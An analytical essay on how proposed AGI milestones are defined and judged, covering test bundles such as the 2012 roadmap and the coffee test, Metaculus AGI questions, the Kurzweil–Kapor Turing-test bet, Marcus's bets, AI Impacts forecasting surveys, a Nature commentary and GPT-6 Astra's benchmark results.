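Combining tests also lowers the chance of success by a given date. Suppose a forecaster gives a machine a 90% chance of passing each of four tests by 2030. If the results are independent, the chance of passing all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. They are probably not independent, because the same advances help with several tests. The chance could be as high as 90% if the failures always coincide, or as low as 60% if they never do.

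### The 2012 roadmap

The most ambitious early bundle came out of a 2009 workshop at the University of Tennessee. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and colleagues mapped the abilities people acquire between birth and adulthood and placed seven scenarios on the map. Each scenario combines a set of tasks with a place to do them.

- Video games. The system learns many games from the picture, the sound and a controller, including games its developers did not know about.
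- Preschool. A robot or an on-screen character plays with blocks and balls and talks to its teachers.
- Reading. The system works through the school reading curriculum and takes the same assessments as the children.
- Stories and scenes. The system watches a film and describes it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence.
- School. A virtual pupil joins a real high-school class by means of a large screen, and its classmates help to assess its social behaviour.
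- Coffee. A robot makes a cup of coffee in a stranger's home.
- Employment. The system can learn to do the jobs that people do for pay. This is the destination on the map.

Adams and colleagues also listed 14 areas of human competence, such as memory, planning and reasoning, and wanted the tasks in a scenario to cover all of them. One preschool task tests whether the system understands what other people believe. Ben moves a ball to a different box while Sam is out of the room, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is.

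They saw that a developer could game a long list of tasks with a "big switch statement", a separate narrow program for each task and a switch that picks the right one. They therefore preferred fairly broad tasks in settings that weren't fixed in advance, such as any preschool rather than one particular preschool. Many of the tasks also require learning, so even a developer who used a switch would need programs that could learn a great deal.

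The roadmap has no rule for passing. Adams and colleagues suggested that a system that did well in 25% of the areas would be interesting, one at 50% would show very substantial progress, and one at 90% would be almost there. They acknowledged that they had no precise measure. The percentages can mislead because learning is just one of the 14 areas, so a system that could do everything except learn would, on paper, cover 13 of them, or 93%.

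Sam Adams returned to the problem in *I-athlon* (Adams, Banavar and Campbell, 2016), which proposed a contest modelled on the decathlon, with events such as planning, understanding video and controlling a body in a virtual world. Software would generate and mark the tests, so an entrant could not win by fooling a judge. Each event would have five levels, four based on human performance and one for superhuman performance. Most events would need more than one ability, so a program that only switches between specialised systems would be less useful.

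The total score would matter most, so one weak event could not keep a system from doing well overall. But a total can hide large gaps. If the organisers added up the levels in ten events, a system at level 5 in six events and level 1 in the other four would score 34 and beat a system at level 3 in all ten, which would score 30. The proposal does not include a pass mark.

### Jobs, coffee and relativity

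Some people have proposed a single feat meant to require many abilities at once. Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, argued in 2005 that human-level AI would mean machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted developers to build one system that could learn thousands of jobs, rather than a special program for each. The threshold of "most" tasks is as ambiguous here as in OpenAI's charter.

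The coffee test comes from an interview in which Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak doubted that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Adams and Arel's group worked out the details. The robot starts outside the front door, rings or knocks, and explains itself to a householder unconnected with its builders. It has to find the kitchen and the equipment, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It also has to respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door or is not welcome.

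Anyone can see whether the robot succeeds on a single visit, but the rules do not specify how many homes it must visit or how often it may fail. As a human comparison, the group thought that a ten-year-old with a week's practice in various homes could succeed in the vast majority of them. They also considered the test very hard to cheat on, because the only economical way to pass would be to build a robot that could learn any similar chore. The designers of the Winograd questions had hoped the same of their test, so it would be safer to test the robot on similar chores too.

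Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed testing a system's scientific originality by training it only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915 (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). This test has a clearer pass rule than most proposals because physicists can compare the system's equations with Einstein's.

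The protocol is difficult because the developers would have to keep every later document out of the training text, including modern introductions to old books. The examiners, who know the answer, could also give it away in how they phrase the problem. A failure would be hard to interpret, since far less text survives from before 1911 than developers use to train a model today.

### "Weakly general AI"

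Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. In January 2020 it opened a question about AGI that became one of the best-known bundles. The original text, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, defines AGI as a single software system that can do four things, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

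1. Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize".
2. Score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge.
3. Do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system works from images of the pages, and its training data must include fewer than ten SAT exams.
4. Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

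The system must also be "unified", so that it can, for example, explain how it solved an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. This requirement is meant to exclude a "big switch" that selects a separate specialised program for each task.

Metaculus later changed the question's title. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) has the same four conditions, but what counted as AGI in 2020 is now called "weakly general AI".

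Some of the conditions are more out of date than others. The Turing-test condition refers to the Loebner Prize, a contest that ended in 2019 without anyone winning its silver medal. The rules for the silver medal changed over the years, and in 2006 they required a program to convince at least two of four judges that it was the human. Judges in San Diego picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. If the Loebner judges were no better at spotting it, it would meet the 2006 requirement in about 94% of attempts. A publicly available model might do worse, because a judge could ask for something that its developers have trained it to refuse.

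The Winograd clause was nearly out of date when the question opened, because a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set two months earlier. This is presumably why the clause requires a "robust version". The suggested set is WinoGrande, which is larger, but it is also public and may now be in a model's training text.

The SAT clause is now the most outdated. The required score was 600 out of 800 in 2016, which should be easy for systems that get full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. In 2020, forecasters could imagine a developer building a program for the exam and choosing how many past papers to give it. Developers now train language models on a large part of the internet, which must include far more than ten SAT papers, and they seldom publish a list of what they used. To meet the clause as written, a company would have to remove the papers and train a new model, and it has little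 reason to do that just to show that it can pass a school exam.

The "unified" clause has become harder to apply because a language model can use a harness to call other programs. If a model starts a separate game-playing program and describes its play, the model can report progress during the game, but much of the skill belongs to the other program. Observers can also credit one system with another's results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed, but its evidence for the imitation game came from earlier GPT models. The paper also warns against crediting Astra with work by a stronger internal model at OpenAI.

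Blockchain News reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, posted on 14 February 2026 that models had already met several of the conditions and that the Atari game remained. That is a reasonable view of what AI can do, but it omits the limit on SAT papers. It also counts achievements by different models, including GPT-3, whereas the question requires one system to meet all the conditions.

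### Twenty-four rooms

In the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player guides an explorer through an underground temple, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and snakes. AI researchers adopted it because points are rare. A program that learns by trying random moves and repeating whatever scores will almost always die before it scores anything, so it has nothing to learn from.

The 100-hour limit made the task harder for the programs of 2020. At 60 frames a second, 100 hours is 21.6 million frames, while researchers often trained their programs on an Atari game for 200 million. The limit therefore tested whether a program could learn from fairly little experience.

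Language models face a different problem because they are slow. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra played the game with pauses. Whether such play meets the clause depends on whether the pauses count toward "the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play". Suppose a model takes ten seconds to choose each action, and each action lasts a quarter of a second in the game. If the pauses count, 100 hours allows only about two and a half hours of play. If they do not, the model may play for the full 100 hours, but the attempt will last about 4,100 hours, or nearly six months.

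The word "equivalent" suggests that only time in the game counts, since the forecasters wanted to limit experience, not thinking time. But pauses make the game easier, because a human player has to time a jump over a skull while it is moving.

A language model may also not be learning the game at all. Players have been writing guides to it for 40 years, so a model trained on the internet may already have the layout of the temple from its training data. The clause requires the system to learn from "just visual inputs". Read strictly, that could exclude any model trained on a guide, although a more lenient reader could object that people use guides too.

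Under the settlement rules, the question can close after a direct demonstration or after a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could meet the conditions, so a company could settle it without running a test. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts he picks decide by majority vote, so he needs only one of them to agree with him.

### The stronger question

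Metaculus has a second question, about the first "general AI system", with harder conditions. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy on a prediction market that uses play money, preserves an early version of them:

1. Reliably pass a two-hour Turing test in which the parties can exchange text, images and audio. The test must be "adversarial", which means that the organisers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour humans.
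2. Control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions.
3. Answer questions from a large exam covering many subjects, with at least 75% right in every subject and 90% on average.
4. Solve at least 90% of a set of programming problems of the kind that companies use in job interviews, with one attempt at each.

The system again has to be unified. It must pass the Turing test "reliably", although under the same clause one successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus's administrators consider the test well designed. It also needs to assemble only one model car.

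Under the third condition, a system that knew everything would fail the whole question if more than a quarter of the official answers in even one subject were wrong. By 26 February 2026, according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the requirement of 75% in every subject had been removed and only the 90% average remained. This is a better condition, but people who forecast before the change were predicting a slightly different event.

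The model car now seems the condition most likely to determine when the question resolves. A system that could do all the office work in the world but could not handle a tiny screw would leave the question open. The question could also resolve too early, because all four tasks are short and a system could finish each of them in an afternoon or so without being able to run a project for a month.

### How the forecasts moved

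The table shows the date the Metaculus community expected for each question. The first three rows come from The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, and the rest come from copies of the Metaculus pages.

| When people forecast | Weakly general AI | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
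| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |

Between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared, the two expected dates moved about 17 and 26 years earlier. Over the next two and a half years, both moved more than a year and a half later, even though models advanced from ordinary school exams to gold-medal scores at the Mathematical Olympiad.

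Forecasters may have decided that the later stages of progress would be slow. For the weaker question, they may also have read the conditions more closely. In Manifold's market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet on "no" and cited the Atari game and unified system requirements, which have little to do with how capable the best models were.

Another forecast makes the Atari game a less convincing explanation. Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) asks when an AI will learn the game in under 30 minutes, and in November 2025 the estimate was April 2026. That was a year and a half earlier than the estimate for weakly general AI, even though that question allows 100 hours. Perhaps the forecasters expected the SAT clause or the paperwork to cause the delay. But only 62 people had answered the game question, compared with about 1,700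 for weakly general AI, so the two groups may just have disagreed.

The forecasts were also very uncertain. In August 2025, the middle half of the forecast in Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) ran from January 2026 to June 2030. For the stronger question, the range shown in Anthony (2020) in late October 2025 was October 2028 to June 2045. No one can tell how many forecasters had the written conditions in mind rather than their own idea of AGI.

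The weaker question still seems to be open. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed it as pending on 4 September 2026, and AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) was still linking news to that entry in early November. When the question closes, its official date may be much earlier, because the rules use the day somebody first publicly described the successful system and its capabilities, rather than the day the judges accepted it.

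### Kurzweil against Kapor

A bet made in 2002 avoided some of these problems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, administers the bet.

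Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, explains the rules. A committee of three chooses the judges and the human participants and writes the detailed procedures. Kurzweil or someone he names takes one seat, Kapor or someone he names takes another, and the two of them choose a neutral third member. A trial then works as follows:

1. Three judges each interview one computer and three humans by text message, for two hours apiece. This takes 24 hours of interviews in all.
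2. The humans and the computer all try to seem human, and all of them may invent a life story.
3. Each judge says whether each of the four is a human or a machine. The computer must fool at least two of the three judges.
4. Each judge also ranks the four from 1 (least human) to 4 (most human). The computer's median rank must be at least as high as the median ranks of two of the three humans.

The computer has to meet both conditions. The ranking prevents it from winning merely because generous judges called everybody human. The test is also demanding. If the judges could not tell the computer from the humans and ranked all four at random, the computer would meet the ranking condition in only 56% of trials (nine in 16). If each judge called only the lowest-ranked party a machine, meeting the ranking condition would guarantee meeting the other, so the computer's chance of passing the trial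 would also be 56%.

This matters because the rules require at least three trials per session but do not specify how many the computer has to pass. With three trials, a perfect imitator would pass at least one 92% of the time, at least two 59% of the time, and all three 18% of the time. The committee will probably have to decide how many passes are required before the final session, and its two partisan members will want different thresholds.

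The rules also define the judges and human participants as people whose intelligence has not been "enhanced" by machines, and give the use of an external computer as an example of enhancement. In 2002 this was probably meant to exclude cyborgs. More than a billion people now use AI, so the committee will have to decide whether the rule disqualifies anyone who regularly uses a chatbot to think, or only someone who consults one during the test.

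Unlike most forecasting questions, the bet has somebody who has agreed to run the test. The rules provide for a final session in 2029, and Kurzweil or a committee member can call for an earlier one if that person raises the money. Kurzweil has not tried to win on a technicality. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), he found Eugene Goostman unconvincing that year and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass.

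Forecasters disagree about how likely Kurzweil is to win. In October 2025 the Metaculus community gave him an 85% chance (Barnett 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). A month later, Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* showed related markets at 52% and 55% for the same event. The recent experiments partly favour Kurzweil. Language models have fooled ordinary people in conversations of five or 15 minutes, but two hours with a determined judge would give them many more chances to make a mistake. AI Forecast Ledger listed a pass by 2029 as "on track" in September 2026.

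Metaculus also has a question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022), about a test with expert judges. The table compares this test's conditions with those of the other two long tests.

| | Stronger Metaculus question | Kurzweil and Kapor | Long, informed, adversarial test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours | Two hours per interview | At least two hours |
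| Judges | Told to ask difficult questions | Three, chosen by the committee | Experts on AI and its weaknesses |
| Humans compared | Not specified | Three | Experts who try to expose the machine |
| Pass rule | "Reliably" pass, with no figure | Fool two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three humans | Half the judges rate it more human than at least 20% of the humans |

The test with expert judges has the strictest conditions but a lenient pass rule. Each judge ranks the machine and five humans, and counts in the machine's favour unless they rank it last. The machine can pass even if half the judges rank it last, three times as many as would do so by chance. In October 2025 the community expected a machine to pass in May 2029.

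### Eight out of ten

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of claims about AI, has used bets to make such claims precise. Elon Musk had said he would be surprised if AGI did not exist by 2029, and in 2022 Marcus challenged him to bet on five tasks. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) recount that Vivek Wadhwa, a technology writer, matched Marcus's stake within hours and that other supporters raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly of the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet alongside the one between Kurzweil and Kapor, but Musk did not reply to the challenge.

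One of the five tasks was to turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check. Another was to write a long, bug-free program without just combining code from existing libraries. Both tasks reappeared in a list of ten that Marcus drew up with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, for a bet on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. The other tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, and writing legal briefs that cite only real cases. Three of the ten set a much higher standard: a book good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, a screenplay good enough for an Oscar, and a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

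Marcus and Brundage would treat success at eight of the ten tasks as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI, according to AGI Society. This rule solves much of the problem with bundles, because no single awkward task can determine when the milestone is met. A machine with an independent 80% chance of passing each task would pass all ten only 11% of the time, but at least eight 68% of the time.

In September 2026, after the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia head Jensen Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Marcus replied that Huang had offered no evidence or definition, and pointed to the ten tasks. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* objects that several of these tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI, and accuses critics such as Marcus of moving the goalposts.

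The list itself is older than GPT-6 Astra, so the charge of moving the goalposts is unfair. But the objection about superintelligence is a good one. The machine may fail only two tasks, so it must pass at least one of the three that require prizewinning work. Hardly any human could do that, so a machine with all the abilities of an ordinary educated adult would fail.

Those three tasks are also the hardest to judge. Nobel committees often wait decades to see whether a discovery was important, but the bet ends in 2027, so its judges would have to guess. They would also have to decide how much of the work a person did, which is already hard to determine for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

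## Whether passing milestones has meant general intelligence

Anyone who lists milestones has to judge which tasks are hard for a machine. AI researchers have made such judgements in surveys since 2016, and many of their forecasts are now old enough to check. If specialists can't tell which tasks machines will manage soon and which will take much longer, a machine that does a task they thought was far off may be less advanced than it seems.

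### Thirty-two tasks

In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, surveyed 352 AI researchers about 32 tasks, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. The researchers estimated how many years it would take until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

Patrick Levermore (2023) checked the forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved ten of the tasks. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine. The table groups the tasks by the chance the researchers had given them. Levermore rounded each chance down to 10%, 50% or 90%, except for four below 10%, which he rounded up.

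| Chance given | Tasks | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 |

He measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *x*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. A 10% forecast adds 0.81 to the total if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't, so the researchers' score was

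(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01)/32 = 0.21.

Levermore thought this score fairly good, but a forecaster who gave each of the 32 tasks a 30% chance would have done about as well, scoring 0.215. The researchers were right about the amount of progress but much less accurate about where it would occur. They did know something about individual tasks, since matching their forecasts to tasks at random would give a worse score, about 0.27 on average, and the rounding worsened their actual score. AI had advanced faster than they expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

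Many of the verdicts are open to dispute. Levermore's 90% interval for the number of tasks achieved ran from 7 to 15, which allows for about three of his passes and five of his fails being wrong, together a quarter of the list. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "feasible", because a laboratory might be able to do a task within a year but never try. Levermore could therefore count only what laboratories had publicly done.

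The writer Scott Alexander graded the same list a few months later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and called the grading "hard and subjective". He counted writing a good high-school history essay as achieved in 2023, whereas Levermore had marked it as not yet achieved. GPT-4 came out between the two gradings, so both may have been right. Alexander's own tables are inconsistent about two tasks, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from a video.

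Small differences in wording can change whether a milestone counts as passed. Alexander's version of one task requires a machine to prove new theorems as hard as those in top mathematics journals, and Levermore's also requires it to generate the theorems. The model behind OpenAI's October 2026 manuscripts proved theorems of that standard, but people had given it the problems. AI therefore achieved the task as Alexander words it, 40 years before the 2016 survey's date of 2066, but may not yet have achieved it as Levermore words it.

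### The same questions six years later

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, mostly with different researchers. The table compares the dates by which each group gave AI an even chance of being able to do each task, and includes Alexander's verdicts as of June 2023.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
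| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of the video game *Angry Birds* | 2020 | 2024 | Not yet |
| Match the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | Not yet |

The 2016 group had placed six tasks too early and six too late. The 2022 group did badly. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they expected, including eight that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of being achieved so soon. AI had already achieved some of the nine, including the poker task, when the survey went out. Three months later, ChatGPT achieved another five, which the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

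Alexander suspects that in both surveys, many respondents simply guessed about five to ten years because that sounded reasonable for a hard problem. In 2016 that guess happened to be right. He also found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order in which the 2022 group expected machines to achieve the tasks and the actual order. This is a serious problem for milestones, because people usually choose them for the intelligence they seem to demand, and even specialists' sense of what is demanding barely predicts what machines will manage next.

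Forecasts of general ability also depend heavily on the question's wording. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the latest survey in the series, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The researchers surveyed gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when asked about automating every occupation, they gave a date of 2098. The two dates are 56 years apart, though they should be close, since a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job.

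### Ahead of schedule

More recent forecasts have mostly erred in the same direction as those of 2022. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including his own. The general public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

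Todd's numerical forecasts were furthest off on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. He forecast that models would reach 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but they reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, but models were already at 53% at the end of 2025.

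He attributes part of the error to thinking in percentage points. If a score doubles each period, a rise from 2% to 4% is followed by 8%, 16% and 32%. Someone who adds two points each time expects 6%, 8% and 10%.

Todd had also expected a wider gap between solving set problems and having new ideas. He gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis was resolved two months later. In mathematics, then, passing the tests was an early sign of a wider ability, which arrived much sooner than experts had expected.

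Median forecasts don't show how much researchers have disagreed about when AI will reach a milestone. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, cites a 2025 panel in which a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

Outside mathematics the evidence is weaker. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and there has been none. *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, and argues that this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. A machine with general intelligence should be useful nearly everywhere. However, the lack of disruption may reflect companies' slow adoption of AI as much as the limits of the machines. By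 Todd's figures, AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025.

*2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of forecasts, found that most of the predictions about 2025 that it checked had overestimated AI, though people who publish bold short-term forecasts are not a fair sample of forecasters. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of that year was 37.2%, whereas one forecaster had expected 75% and the exam's organisers had thought 50% plausible.

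Accurate forecasts of test scores also tell us little about who is right on general intelligence. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later. Both groups can correctly predict that a benchmark score will rise and still disagree about what the rise means.

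### The commentary in Nature

In February 2026, four academics argued that the accumulated passes had already settled the matter. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in the journal Nature, concluded that current language models are generally intelligent. They are a philosopher, a computer scientist, a linguist and a specialist in data science and philosophy. (The linguist, Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the imitation experiments in San Diego.)

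Chen and colleagues start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They think no single test can establish this and any exact threshold would be arbitrary. But we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way.

Erika Johnson's account of the commentary for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, at the level of a Turing test. The next is expert performance, including Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that language models had reached the first two levels, and that hardly any human reaches the third.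 By this standard, a general intelligence need not be perfect, know everything, work like a human brain or surpass people.

They also answered a series of objections:

- Language models state falsehoods with confidence. People also have false memories and assert them confidently.
- Language models have no bodies. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this did not diminish his intelligence.
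- They have no goals of their own. An oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent.
- They have no model of the world. Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different.
- They need far more training data than a child. A chess master who took ten years to reach a given standard plays as well as one who took a single year.

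The commentary's answer about chess is right that a slow learner can end up just as skilled. But if general intelligence includes being able to pick up an unfamiliar job, then speed of learning is part of it, because an employer teaching a new procedure cannot supply a million examples.

### Replies from philosophers

Philosophers discussed the commentary the day it appeared, under *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin revived the imaginary machine that has a stored reply to everything to argue that behaviour alone cannot be the criterion of intelligence. In his view, it doesn't matter that nobody could build the machine, because the example only has to establish the principle. He added that language models show that an unintelligent system does not need to be nearly as large as that machine.

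That last step assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is what he wants to prove. His argument about evidence was better. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, but they should look harder if they know that a nearby factory makes convincing imitations. Similarly, we can infer more from a person's answers than from identical answers by a machine built to produce them. An Olympiad medal is good evidence of a teenager's wider abilities because we know what else such teenagers can do, but a machine's other abilities have to be tested.

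The philosopher Edward Feser, whom *Why The Recent Claims Of AGI Fail* quotes at length, went further, writing that the whole cascade of evidence amounts to the Turing test again and that a Turing test cannot tell real intelligence from a clever simulation. If he is right, no list of feats, however long, could show that a machine is intelligent. His objection does not address what machines can do, which is what most people who use milestones want to know.

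Other critics accepted the commentary's approach but found gaps in it. Daniel Story pointed out that the commentary defines general intelligence by comparison with humans, but dismisses the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Will Conner, who stressed that he was no expert, thought general intelligence might require forming new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursuing them flexibly. He argued that an oracle could be intelligent without being *generally* intelligent. Hawking is also a poor example of a mind without a body, since he had a body and pursued his own goals. *Turing cycles*, a response from the same week, objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the terms were interchangeable.

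Another commenter raised a practical difference between human and machine errors. A philosophy professor who is unsure of an answer can usually say so, which is a useful warning. On Humanity's Last Exam, models' stated confidence was at first a very poor guide to their accuracy. Someone who delegates work needs to know which parts to check, so this kind of error matters more than the comparison with false memories suggests.

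Not everyone was hostile. Martin Peterson found the commentary fairly convincing, and reminded readers that it was a short opinion piece.

The argument that each additional pass strengthens the evidence for general intelligence depends on how independent the tests are. Suppose an observer thinks a machine is equally likely to be general or narrow, that a general machine would pass every test, and that a narrow one would pass each with probability ½. If the tests are independent, the odds that the machine is general after five passes are 2⁵, or 32 to 1. But suppose a narrow machine's results all depend on the same thing, such as whether its training text covered that style of question. It then has a ½ chance of passing all five and otherwise passes none, so the odds after five passes are only 2 to 1.

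The tests that Chen and colleagues cite fall somewhere between these cases. Conversation, Olympiad problems and PhD-level questions are different tasks, so a single trick is unlikely to explain success at all of them. Yet they are all short, set by someone else and answered in text. Passing another test of this kind would add much less evidence of general intelligence than a month of successful work in an unfamiliar job.

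### The "AGI era"

The argument moved from philosophers to company heads in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman called it the beginning of the "AGI era" and said he personally thought "we're there". Within days, Huang announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AGI Society responded on 10 September by comparing the model's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years, and noted that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

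Its comparison includes the coffee test, Nilsson's employment test and some less familiar ones. In the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from how they built it. The test was meant to detect creativity, but language models meet its requirement almost too easily. Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers have no detailed account of how the models' abilities arose. If the designers can explain neither a model's poems nor its ordinary emails, the test no longer distinguishes between them.

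The society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for both the Lovelace Test and the imitation game. Its direct results for Astra came mainly from recent benchmarks, and OpenAI reported most of them.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Expert-level mathematics | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Professional work | 59.3% |
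| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Programming and system administration | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Specialist questions in many subjects | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | Business tasks across several applications | 41.4% |

The percentages are not on a common scale, because each benchmark's designers chose its difficulty. The pattern is still odd by human standards, since few people can do any of the mathematics, while many office workers move information between applications all day. If AGI means the full range of human intellectual work, the bottom row is better evidence against Huang's claim than the top row is for it, at least until someone shows that competent people fail the bottom row's tasks as often.

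Independent measures were also mixed. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and behind models from Anthropic and Meta. It also ranked lower than Sol on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, although a leap in general ability should have improved its results on both measures.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

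The most striking evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal, predict what each action will do and plan how to reach the goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation designed the games to require only very basic knowledge, so that a machine could not rely on what it had read. Human testers have solved all of them.

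ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses, at several settings for how much it reasons before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses the history when it grows long.

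Increasing the reasoning setting from medium to maximum raised Astra's score by 24 points in the standard harness but barely changed it with the adapter. Astra therefore probably struggled in the standard harness mainly because it kept losing its earlier work, not because the games were too hard. The standard runs also cost more at maximum effort, about $26,000 compared with $17,000 with the adapter.

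Critics told Live Science that the adapter is proprietary and that rival developers cannot use it. This is a good reason to rank competing models by the standard score. The higher score, achieved with the adapter, is a fairer measure of what a machine can do, because people also remember their own reasoning while they play. But if the pass mark were 90%, the same model would pass on the higher score and fail on the standard one.

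The published figure also changed, from 98.6% in a draft that journalists saw before the launch to 99.9% later on OpenAI's website. ARC Prize's results include both numbers, at different effort settings, so OpenAI may have switched to the higher one, though the difference is trivial.

Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it also wrote down each game's rules as compact logical statements and invented a shorthand for planning moves. This is relevant to the dispute over the Nature commentary, because a system that works out an unfamiliar game's rules and uses them to predict what will happen has a model of that small world.

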